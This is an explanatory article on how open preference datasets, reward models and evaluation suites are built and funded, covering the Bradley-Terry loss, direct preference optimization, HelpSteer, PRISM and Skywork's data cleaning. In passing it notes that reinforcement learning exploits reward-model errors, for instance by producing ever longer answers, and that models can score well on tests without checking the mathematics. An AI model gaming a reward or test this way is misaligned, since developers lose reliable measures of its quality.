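# Who builds and funds open preference datasets, reward models and evaluation suites for AI

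## What preference data, reward models and evaluation suites do

Developers use preference data and reward models to turn a raw language model into an assistant, and evaluation suites to measure how well it works. A preference dataset is a collection of prompts with competing answers and a record of which answer a judge preferred. A reward model is a language model trained on such records to score any answer. An evaluation suite is a maintained set of test questions with scoring code and, usually, a public ranking. Large AI laboratories build all three and keep most of what they build private. A small group of nonprofits, companies, universities and volunteers builds open versions that anyone can download.

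Preference data, reward models and evaluation suites all serve post-training, the training that follows pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across much of the internet. The resulting base model does little except continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, made Tülu 3 405B from the same base model. Tülu 3 405B gave Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped.

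Part of that change comes from instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference tuning follows and uses comparisons between answers. Comparisons help because nobody can write a formula for a clear or tactful answer, and picking the better of two answers is easier for both people and models than writing a good one.

### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose the prompt is "Explain the concept of opportunity cost in economics." An instruction-tuned model writes two answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Answer A defines the term and adds that an hour of study costs a student an hour's wages. Answer B gives a correct definition in one dense paragraph. A labeller prefers A. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make one preference pair. Some labellers also rate how strong their preference is (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point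 scale), though developers usually reduce the rating to a plain choice before training. Because the choice only compares the two answers, a model can learn from the pair even if both are right or both are wrong.

A language model can take the labeller's place. Developers give this judge model some instructions, the prompt and both answers, and ask it which answer is better. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a judge model's labels are consistent but biased. GPT-4, for instance, tends to favour longer answers and answers that resemble its own. Collecting more labels from the same judge will not average out such a bias.

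One pair teaches a model very little, so developers collect many. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers produces six pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. Tülu 3 used about a million pairs.

The developers then train a reward model on the pairs. They usually take a copy of the instruction-tuned model and attach a small output layer that produces a single number instead of the next word. The reward model can then score answers that no labeller has read. In reinforcement learning, the model under training answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In rejection sampling, the model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and developers train it further on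 the highest-scoring ones. In best-of-N sampling, the system writes N answers to a user's question and shows only the highest-scoring one, without changing any parameters. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists filtering training data as a use.

A reward model only approximates the labellers' judgement, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit its errors. If labellers chose longer answers slightly too often, a long training run may produce ever longer answers. Developers therefore reduce the reward by a penalty that grows as the model being trained moves further from its original behaviour.

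People use evaluation suites to choose between versions of a model. Some suites contain questions with known answers, so a program can check the model's responses. Others use a judge model to compare answers. Arena, a public website, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and lets them vote on which is better, so its results have the same form as preference pairs. Suites for testing reward models measure how often a reward model gives the best answer its highest score.

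### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often a judge picks one answer over the other:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. In training, the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

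loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose A about 73% of the time. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is about 1.31. Equal scores would give a loss of about 0.69 either way. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs. Each pair pushes the chosen answer's score up and the other answer's score down, with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. In this example, that is 0.27 if the labeller chose A and 0.73 if the labeller chose B. Pairs that the model already orders correctly and with confidence therefore hardly change it.

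The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same result as any other pair one point apart, so a single score has no meaning by itself. Training also doesn't fix how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another.

The formula also assumes that preferences can be ranked on a single scale. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives the example of a person who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, a cycle that no three scores can reproduce. Disagreement between labellers is a different problem. A probability of 0.73 that A is preferred may mean that everyone leans mildly towards A, or that 73 per cent of people firmly want A and the rest firmly want B. The score gap is the same in both cases, and a model that learns to maximise the score will give everyone A.

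### Direct preference optimization and checkable rewards

Developers can also use preference pairs without training a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward function, reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has an exact best solution. They turned that solution around. The reward of an answer then equals a constant, β, times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since tuning began, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the language model's own probabilities take the place of the scores:

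loss = −log sigmoid(β × [change in log-probability of chosen answer − change in log-probability of rejected answer])

With β at 0.1, a model that has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 6 has a gap of 1, and its loss is again 0.31. The loss would be the same if the model had lowered the chosen answer by 2 and the rejected one by 12. This is a weakness because in practice both probabilities often fall, and it is unclear which other answers become more likely. In several comparisons that Lambert cites, the method also performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning, possibly because its pairs usually come from other models or earlier versions rather than the current model. Open projects still began adopting it in late 2023 because it is far simpler to run.

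Some tasks need no preference data. If the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a short program can extract the final number from the answer, compare it with 77 and return a reward of 1 or 0. If the prompt asks for code, the program can run the code against a set of tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's account of its post-training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this kind of training, and OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made it famous. A verifiable reward is much harder to exploit than a learned one because it checks the answer directly instead of estimating what labellers would think of it. Developers can therefore repeat the same problems hundreds of times, and many drop the drift penalty. However, a problem that the model always solves, or never solves, provides no signal, since every attempt earns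 the same reward. A correct answer also scores 1 even if its explanation is unreadable.

Developers in 2026 still need preferences for tasks with no answer key, such as explanations, advice, fiction, tone and formatting. Even models built for reasoning get a round of preference tuning. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1 mixed checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Rubrics have begun to make the distinction between checkable tasks and matters of taste less clear. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt, which a judge model applies to each answer. For a request to suggest five artefacts for a museum exhibit, one item might require exactly five artefacts, which is easy to check, and another might require engaging language, which is a matter of taste. It is less settled whether the preferences must come from people. In academic tests, AI-labelled preferences perform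 about as well as human ones, but according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and no study has found the best balance between the two across a broad range of tasks.

### Open weights and full openness

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can run it and train it further, but they may know nothing about the data it was trained on. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and usually with checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. Lambert lists 26 notable reports from 2025 on reasoning models and their data. Of these, 24 came with open weights, and only ten of those 24 also came with all or most of the training data.

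Official definitions fall between the two. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires open weights, open code and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it. A model can therefore count as open source even if its developers keep its preference pairs private. The Model Openness Framework instead sorts models into three tiers by which components their developers release. Some companies market models with restrictive licences as "open source", which critics call openwashing.

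Human preference data is the hardest part to release openly. As of 2026, Lambert finds no open model released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Much of this data comes from specialist vendors, whose standard contracts often forbid buyers from publishing it.

### Who builds the open versions

Researchers outside the large laboratories need all three products because each lets them check something the others don't. If a model flatters its users, the cause may lie in the labels, the reward model or the tuning method. With the preference data, a researcher can look for flattery among the chosen answers, remove it and train again. With an open reward model, the researcher can test for the problem more directly by writing a flattering answer and a frank one and comparing their scores. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *RewardBench* that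 such tests help to show which values a reward model contains. With an open evaluation suite, other people can then ask the retrained model the same questions and check the claimed improvement.

Cost is the more ordinary reason to use open preference data. A university group can seldom pay for a large labelling campaign, and Rafailov and colleagues assumed that most users of their method would want to reuse public datasets. An existing reward model can't always replace the data. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can give much worse results when the reward model and the model being trained come from different families, so even a highly ranked reward model may not be useful. A group that works with an unusual base model may have to train its own reward model, which requires preference pairs.

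Organisations release these resources openly for very different reasons. The Allen Institute for AI publishes complete training recipes. The chip maker NVIDIA has released the largest recent sets of human preferences, called HelpSteer. Skywork, a Chinese model developer, is best known in this field for its reward models, and Arena for its ranking of models. Stanford researchers developed direct preference optimization. EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer group on the chat service Discord, maintains a widely used program for testing language models.

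| Kind of builder | Example | What it releases | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit institute | Allen Institute for AI | Fully open models, preference data, reward models, evaluation suites | Philanthropy, chiefly the fortune of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and public grants |
| Chip maker | NVIDIA | HelpSteer preference datasets, Nemotron models | Its own revenue, mostly from chips for AI |
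| Model company | Skywork | Skywork-Reward reward models | Its parent, the Chinese internet company Kunlun Tech |
| Evaluation company | Arena | Public ranking from users' votes, some of the vote data | Investors, and fees from AI developers |
| University group | Stanford University | Direct preference optimization, with code | University funds and research grants |
| Volunteer collective | EleutherAI | LM Evaluation Harness, open models and datasets | Donations, grants and donated computing time |

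## How open preference datasets are made and what the labels cost

Developers make most open preference datasets in the same way. They collect prompts, have models answer them, write instructions for labellers, gather the labels, discard the bad ones and publish the rest under a licence. The datasets differ mainly in who does the labelling and who pays for it. Anthropic hired crowdworkers in 2022 for HH-RLHF, one of the first general-purpose sets. NVIDIA has paid labelling companies for its HelpSteer series since 2023. A team led from the University of Oxford built PRISM on research grants, and Meta paid for a much larger set, Community Alignment, in 2025. UltraFeedback used GPT-4 instead of people to grade the answers, and the Allen Institute for AI adopted AI labelling for Tülu 3 and for Olmo 3, its later family of fully open models.

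### Prompts and answers

Chatbot users supply many of the prompts without pay. More than 95% of the prompts in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. NVIDIA's researchers sorted these prompts into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly across them and gave extra weight to the most complex requests. They dropped prompts that involved code or languages other than English because their labellers could not judge them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes both, with specialists to label them, and also draws on WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations that the Allen Institute published.

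Chat logs contain few questions that people disagree on because of their values, so Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had participants write their own prompts. Each participant held six conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to them, and two on something people in their community argue about. For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, a Llama model wrote 1,146 everyday prompts, professional translators translated them into four other languages, and labellers then added their own prompts (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

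Models write nearly all the answers. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's own models wrote about 86%, Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, wrote 8%, and human labellers wrote 6%. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA used 17 models from several companies and always paired answers from two different models. For licensing reasons, NVIDIA replaced ChatGPT's replies in the borrowed conversations with replies from other models, and signed a contract with Mistral for the right to publish the answers of two of its models. PRISM used 21 models and told each to keep its answers within 50 words, so that length would not sway the ratings.

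### Instructions and labellers

NVIDIA wants its labellers to apply a common standard. For HelpSteer3, they rate each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and explain the choice in a sentence or two. They may search the web but not use a language model. For code, they also check whether a program has enough comments and follows an accepted style. These instructions affect what a reward model learns. Wang and colleagues tested reward models on JudgeBench, which measures whether a model can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. A reward model trained only on the code labels scored 54.8% on the coding questions, barely above chance. One trained only on the science labels scored 66.7% on the same questions.

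PRISM and Community Alignment were designed to record how people's preferences differ. PRISM gave participants no definition of a good answer. They rated answers by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. For Community Alignment, Meta told labellers to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value.

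Labelling workforces have grown and become more specialised. Anthropic used 115 people for HH-RLHF, and 28 of them supplied most of the labels. NVIDIA used about 1,000 labellers in the United States for HelpSteer2, all through the data-labelling company Scale AI. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3. Scale AI managed the general, science and code parts, and the translation company Translated managed the multilingual part. Science labellers needed a relevant degree, and code labellers needed software engineering experience.

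PRISM recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a site that finds paid participants for studies. Before rating anything, they answered a survey about their background and values. Few other datasets link people's choices to such detailed profiles, which is why *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM to experiment with tuning models to individual users. The sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

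Even Meta struggled to recruit a cross-section of the public for its Community Alignment dataset. The 3,603 labellers came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. But 69% of the Indian labellers were men, and people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. The vendor also required everyone to know some English, because its auditors read the labellers' explanations in English. Meta ran a second round of recruitment and identified a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

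### Removing bad labels

Quality control takes up much of the work. For HelpSteer2, three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two labellers' scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

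A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between labellers, and 0 means no more than chance. The formula squares the gap between two ratings, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. Early labels for helpfulness had a kappa of 0.465. NVIDIA and Scale AI raised it to 0.706 by clarifying the guidelines, having people review every label at least twice and removing unreliable labellers. Dropping the pairs with the largest remaining disagreements raised it to 0.791. In total, they discarded about half of the labels.

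HelpSteer3 reports a kappa of 0.890, but its filter accounts for part of that figure. NVIDIA collects three to five labels for each pair, keeps the three that agree most, and drops the pair if those three lie more than two points apart. If five people give −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, the filter keeps the first three, whose average rounds to −2. The published label then records that the first answer is better and leaves out the two people who preferred the second. This is a sensible way to remove careless work, but it also removes honest minority opinions.

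Meta checked labellers for attention rather than agreement. New labellers first completed ten practice tasks, including attention checks in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. Meta removed anyone who failed two of these checks. Auditors also read samples of the labellers' written explanations. In all, Meta removed more than 350 people for repeated failures.

The choice of vendor may affect the labels. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's labellers mostly chose a clear winner, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train labellers differently, though Translated's multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so the answers differed less in quality.

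### Licences and sponsors

Anthropic released HH-RLHF under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The HelpSteer sets carry a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use if the user credits NVIDIA. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, also allows commercial use. PRISM has one licence for its participants' words and a stricter, non-commercial one for the models' answers. Its terms also forbid attempts to identify participants. Labels from a commercial judge such as GPT-4 are also subject to its developer's terms, which may restrict use of the labels in competing products.

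| Dataset | Size | Labellers | Agreement | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 169,352 pairs | 115 crowdworkers | One label per pair | Anthropic |
| PRISM (2024) | 68,371 rated answers in 8,011 conversations | 1,500 study participants | One rater per conversation | Research grants |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 10,681 pairs | About 1,000 contractors | 0.791 for helpfulness | NVIDIA |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 contractors, many of them specialists | 0.890 | NVIDIA |
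| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 choices among up to four answers | 3,603 contractors | At least ten labellers on 2,582 prompts | Meta |

Meta provided PRISM's main project grant, and Microsoft provided computing time. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation paid for additional annotation through New York University. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers gave access to their models or credits to use them.

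### Labels from models

UltraFeedback, which researchers at Tsinghua University and their partners released in 2023, set the pattern for preference datasets labelled by AI. It has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and GPT-4 scored every answer for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The Allen Institute adapted this method for Tülu 3, using GPT-4o to judge the answers. It published about 270,000 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter version and about 335,000 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Some developers combine human and AI labels, as Skywork did for its 40-million-pair SynPref-40M.

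The Allen Institute labelled much of Olmo 3's preference data without a judge. It took the chosen answers from Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rejected answers from a far smaller Qwen3 model. This method assumes that the larger model gives the better answer, and it mainly requires computing time. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traced the models behind Olmo 3 through public documents and code, and found that Qwen3 32B also served as a judge during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

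### The cost of 10,000 pairs

Suppose a developer wants labels for 10,000 pairs. If three people judge each pair, each judgement takes ten minutes, and the pay is $20 an hour, the work takes 5,000 hours and costs $100,000, or $10 a pair. A judge model that processes 3,000 tokens (word fragments) per pair, at $3 per million tokens, costs $90 in total, or less than a cent a pair, so the human labels cost about 1,100 times as much.

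Published figures provide a check on some of these assumptions. PRISM paid £9 an hour, and Community Alignment paid $28 to $90, depending on the labeller's education and country. The HelpSteer papers describe how Scale AI sets pay but give no hourly rate. The token count looks reasonable because an average HelpSteer3 pair, including the conversation before it, has about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,500 tokens, which leaves about another 1,500 for instructions.

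Careful judging costs more than $90. Judge models can favour whichever answer comes first, so developers often run each pair in both orders, as Meta did in its experiments. The judge may also write out its reasoning, and the estimates below assume 500 written tokens per judgement at $15 per million tokens.

| Labeller | Assumptions | Cost of 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People at $20 an hour | Three labels per pair, ten minutes each | $100,000 |
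| People at PRISM's rate | The same | £45,000 |
| People at Community Alignment's rates | The same | $140,000 to $450,000 |
| People at Community Alignment's rates, with half the labels discarded | Six labels bought for every three kept | $280,000 to $900,000 |
| Judge model, choice only | One reading | $90 |
| Judge model with written reasoning | Both orders | $330 |
| Judge model with written reasoning | 32 judgements, averaged | $5,280 |

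The last row follows a method that Wang and colleagues tested with a generative reward model, which writes a critique before it gives a score. Averaging 32 scores raised its accuracy on JudgeBench from 75.1% to 78.6%. Even this expensive form of AI labelling costs about a twentieth of the lowest dollar estimate for human labelling.

The estimates for human labelling leave out vendors' fees, reviewers and the researchers' own time, so real projects cost more. But ten minutes is too long for some tasks. PRISM's participants each took about 70 minutes to complete the survey and all their conversations. At £9 an hour, their pay comes to £15,750 in total, or about 58 pence for each message whose answers they rated. A university group can raise that sum. If each choice in Community Alignment took five minutes, its labellers earned between $540,000 and $1.75 million in total, which few groups outside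 large companies could afford.

### Whether AI labels are as good

AI labels do well in direct comparisons with human labels. Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that people liked summaries from models trained on human or AI labels about equally often. Lambert interprets the academic tests the same way. NVIDIA's researchers disagree, based on reward models they made by training the same starting model, Llama 3.3 70B, on several preference datasets. They tested these reward models on JudgeBench and on RM-Bench, which includes wrong answers that look more polished than the right ones.

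| Training data | Labels | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English parts | People | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | People | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3, all parts | People | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | People | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | People and models | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Preference | People and models | 73.6% | 64.9% |

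The human-labelled sets score higher, but by less than the best results suggest. Wang and colleagues emphasise a lead of more than five points over the best older dataset, which they get by choosing a different part of HelpSteer3 for each test. The complete HelpSteer3 set beats INF-ORM-Preference by only about two points on each test. The datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and size, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone.

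Differences among human-labelled sets are much larger. In an earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on four of them and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, the Allen Institute's first test suite for reward models. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, compared with 79.1% for OpenAssistant, 73.9% for HH-RLHF and 66.1% for the original HelpSteer, which had only one labeller per answer and drew its answers from a single model. Careful collection seems to matter more than human labelling itself.

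NVIDIA's main objection to AI labels is that the judge's mistakes limit the quality of the data. GPT-4 picks the right answer on RewardBench only about 86% of the time. But ArmoRM, a much smaller reward model whose training data included GPT-4's output, scored 90.8%, higher than both GPT-4 and the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. A judge's accuracy therefore doesn't strictly limit the accuracy of a model trained on its labels, at least when developers combine those labels with other data. ArmoRM's lead over the HelpSteer2 model is less impressive, because it comes mostly from the reasoning questions. In the mathematics questions in that group, right and wrong answers are formatted differently, so a reward model can score well without checking the mathematics.

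Human labels also have biases. Wang and colleagues tested the reward model trained on HelpSteer3's English parts on pairs of short answers, one correct and one wrong. It ranked the correct answer higher 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when they made the wrong answer longer. For the model trained on the multilingual part, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. People labelled both parts, so a preference for long answers is not unique to AI judges.

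A better test score also does not guarantee a more useful reward model. The multilingual reward model came first on RM-Bench, but a chatbot NVIDIA trained with it scored 69.8 on Arena Hard, a test built from difficult user prompts. The same chatbot scored 87.0 when trained with the English reward model and 80.7 with an older one trained on HelpSteer2. None of these runs used a reward model trained on AI labels, so they do not show which kind of label produces the better assistant.

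Wang and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, although they had the strongest judge models. This suggests that expert labels are worth paying for on some tasks, but not that a university group should buy ordinary ones. AI labels are also faster to produce. NVIDIA chose the models for HelpSteer3 in August 2024 and published the labels in March 2025. By then, newer models had overtaken many of them. A judge model, by contrast, can label new answers from the model a developer is training.

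### Disagreement and lost views

AI labels look weakest where people disagree for good reasons. A judge model with one set of instructions applies one standard to everyone, and PRISM shows how much disagreement that can hide. Among its US participants, even the most popular of the 21 models had only a 45% chance of being a person's first choice when its answer was in the opening set of up to four. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and a Llama model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia.

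The choice of human labellers raises the same problem. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups of 100 Americans choose one model for everyone. Compared with representative groups, all-white groups tended to choose models that the whole population rated slightly higher but non-white participants rated lower, so a good average score can conceal a loss for a minority.

Hiring more varied annotators does not help if all the answers they judge express the same outlook. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about answers to everyday prompts. The answers ranged from traditional to secular and from security-focused to self-expressive, two dimensions taken from research on world values. People in every country varied widely on both. The study also tested 21 language models in English, and almost all their answers were secular and self-expressive, which matched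 only 41% of people's preferences. That figure may exaggerate the gap, because the main analysis left out cases where someone chose Llama's standard answer.

The researchers then tested how this sameness affects training. They used PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o choose the answer in each pair that was closer to a given value, such as tradition. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on PRISM's original answers by direct preference optimization beat its untuned version on traditional values only 53% of the time. The researchers also had a single model write four answers at once, told to make them "represent diverse values". Training on those answers raised the figure to 82%. GPT-4o chose the labels in both cases, so the improvement came from the answers.

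Meta used this method to write the answers for Community Alignment. It costs almost nothing extra, and developers who rely on AI labels can use it too. They can also specify whose values a judge model should apply. In Meta's checks on PRISM answers, the GPT-4o judge matched human labels 86% of the time on tradition versus secularism and 78% on security versus self-expression. However, the developer must decide in advance which values to name, whereas human labellers bring their own, including ones the developer hasn't thought of. Kirk and colleagues suggest using PRISM to calibrate judge models against a wider range of people. Developers could run a stricter check on the 2,582 Community Alignment prompts with at least ten labellers each, by testing whether a judge that answers on behalf of different groups reproduces the split among real people.

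## How open reward models are trained and who releases them

A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, turns each token it reads into a list of 4,096 numbers, and its output layer converts the latest list into a probability for each of about 128,000 possible next tokens. To make a scalar reward model, developers replace that layer with one that multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a single score. In the standard design that Lambert describes, the new layer uses the list for the last token of the answer, because by then the model has read the whole prompt and answer.

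Developers then train the whole network on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They usually go through the pairs only once, to keep the model from memorising them. Finally, they check how often the model scores the chosen answer higher on pairs held back from training. Random scores would be right half the time. The check means little if the training data includes test material. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from its 2024 training set because they overlapped with prompts in RewardBench, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026).

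### Reward models that write a judgement

A generative reward model keeps the language model's original output layer, so it can write text before it chooses an answer. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one that first lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. If a user asks for a three-sentence summary, for example, a fourth sentence is a material difference, but bold type is immaterial. The model then turns the material differences into a short rubric, judges both answers on each item, and picks a winner.

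Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, first wrote judgements of this kind for about 109,000 public preference pairs. The researchers gave it only the prompt and the list of differences when it wrote each rubric, which made it harder to invent criteria to justify an early choice. They kept the judgements that matched the original labels and trained Qwen3 8B to imitate 50,000 of them. They then applied reinforcement learning to 5,000 harder pairs, which the model had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. Wrong verdicts received no reward, and right verdicts received more if the model had also found the differences listed in the reference judgement, so a lucky guess based on length received little.

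The finished model scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. Chen and colleagues report that it beats every open reward model on average, but their comparison omits the scalar models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The Skywork model built on the same Qwen3 8B scored 93.7% and 82.6%. It was trained on 26 million pairs, hundreds of times as many as Chen's model, so the gap doesn't prove that the scalar design is better, but it does mean that writing out a judgement doesn't make up for lacking a large, clean dataset.

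Generative models use the extra computation to write out reasons that people can read, and some accept new criteria without retraining. This reasoning also helps with problems that take several steps to solve. On JudgeBench's coding questions, OpenAI's general reasoning model o3-mini chose correctly every time at its highest effort setting, while Skywork's main 8-billion-parameter model did so 78.6% of the time. Skywork's model did better on knowledge questions, where reasoning can't supply a missing fact, by 76.6% to 67.5%.

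But generative reward models use more compute per judgement than scalar models, and those that compare answers in pairs also make more judgements. If a reinforcement learning run produces eight answers to a prompt, a scalar model scores each answer once. A pairwise generative model needs 28 judgements to cover every pair, or 56 if it compares each pair in both orders, as the judge in *Open Rubric System* (2026) does.

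### How Skywork cleaned 40 million pairs

Liu and colleagues at Skywork thought open reward models had stopped improving. Of the 20 best models on RewardBench, 16 shared a starting model or had very similar training data, and higher scores there often didn't carry over to newer tests. The researchers first tried generating new answers to existing prompts, but this cost too much, so they decided to clean up existing data instead. Their dataset, SynPref-40M, combines 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models, and over 95% are in English.

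The first stage took eight rounds and covered fewer than a million pairs. Language models wrote notes on each pair: the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what the user probably wanted and how to judge the pair. Human annotators then checked a selection of pairs using these notes. They could search the web, consult language models or have one run code, but they had to make the final choice themselves.

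In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on pairs labelled by people. For every mistake, they searched the pool for up to eight similar pairs. When a prediction was correct but not fully confident, they added fewer pairs, such as four at 60% confidence and one at 95%. Several language models then labelled the new pairs after reading similar examples from the human-labelled set.

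The researchers filtered the remaining pairs without human labelling. They used two reward models, the best one from the first stage and another that they trained only on human-checked pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with the second model and with either the first model or the language-model judges. About 26 million pairs passed the whole process and became the training set. The other 14 million failed the checks, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some were probably sound.

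Many of the rejected pairs were still useful with their labels reversed. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filters had kept and 92% of those the filters had flipped. Skywork trained seven models on the 26 million pairs and an eighth, experimental model on the same pairs plus flipped ones. The table compares each model's accuracy, in per cent, with that of INF-ORM, the previous best open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters.

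| Starting model | Average | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 65.3 | 61.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 70.5 | 67.6 | 68.3 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 69.5 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 73.4 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 75.1 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 93.7 |
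| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 65.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 67.4 | 66.6 | 64.3 | 89.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 69.2 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 80.0 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 83.4 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with flipped pairs | 88.6 | 83.4 | 96.0 | 89.3 | 87.2 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 97.8 |
| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1 70B) | 73.8 | 70.2 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 76.5 | 95.1 |

PPE Preference consists of human votes from Arena, while PPE Correctness consists of questions with known answers. RMB covers 49 kinds of everyday tasks. On average, even the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat INF-ORM, which is about 40 times its size. The starting model still mattered a great deal. With the same data, the model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.5 points higher than the one built on Qwen3 8B.

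Training with the new reward models also improved chatbots. Liu and colleagues instruction-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which then averaged 33.2 on four chat tests. Reinforcement learning with Skywork's older 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered the average to 31.6, while the new one raised it to 40.9, just above the 40.2 of Meta's own finished version. The same Llama-based reward model raised Qwen2.5 7B from 40.0 to 52.3, so Malik and colleagues' warning about mixing model families doesn't apply in every case.

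### Quality against quantity

Liu and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. The table shows the reward model's average benchmark score at the start and after the eighth round.

| Treatment of the pairs | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by models, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
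| Filtering guided by human labels | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with wrong labels flipped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

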